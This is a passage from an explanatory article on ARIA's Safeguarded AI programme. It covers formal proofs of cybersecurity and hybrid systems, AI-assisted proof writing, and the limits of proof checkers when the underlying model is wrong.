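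ARIA's stated reasons for the move to cybersecurity are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard, but cybersecurity largely avoids that problem. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that the ways to attack a program over a network are bounded and can in principle be described completely. The argument does not cover deception of employees, misconfigured systems or physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. Within those limits, the environment is a stream of bits, and a proof can cover every possible stream.

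The call's main precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified software withstood determined attacks by expert hackers, even on a helicopter with people on board. This shows that such proofs can work on a real vehicle, but the HACMS proofs concerned attacks on software and did not cover how the aircraft flies in a storm.

Hybrid systems remain part of the programme's theoretical work. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for models that mix discrete control, continuous motion, chance and neural networks, and she names hybrid automata as one of the existing languages it should include. ARIA's *Funded projects* (2026) lists active projects led by Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, two of the researchers who developed neural abstractions.

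Giacobbe's project is about supermartingale certificates, which extend barrier functions to systems with random behaviour. A certificate assigns a number V ≥ 0 to every state, with V ≥ 1 in all unsafe states. From any state, the average value of V at the next step must be no higher than its current value. The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most V at the start. If V starts at 0.01, the risk is at most 1%, however long the system runs. As with the cells, the result depends on the probabilities in the model.

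Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027.

### What AI has made cheaper

Proofs about software used to take years of work. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA's call cites both figures and contrasts them with a 2025 test in which AI models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in Rust, and 27% in Lean. Those were general-purpose models, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

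Developers have since used AI on complete programs too. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how developers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

Nobody has to trust the AI in such work, because a small program checks every step of the proof. For hybrid systems, an AI model could likewise propose an envelope, an invariant and a dL proof for a new vehicle, and KeYmaera X's core of about 2,000 lines would reject any mistake in the reasoning. However, the figures above are for ordinary programs, so they don't show how well AI handles proofs about differential equations or large neural networks.

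A proof checker doesn't protect against errors in the model. If an AI wrongly writes that the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s² on a wet road, the checker accepts the number and verifies a proof that is correct for the model but doesn't apply to the real car. AI can make models easier to write and help find gaps in them by suggesting unusual situations or comparing the model with recorded data, but somebody still has to compare the result with the real world. In Ammann's view, as AI takes over more of the proof search, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those with particular care.

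In ARIA's cybersecurity projects, an independent team attacks each component after it is proved, looking for what the proof did not cover, such as an incomplete specification or an assumption that fails in practice. The call for projects divides the work into eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one to attack it, and one to review the results.
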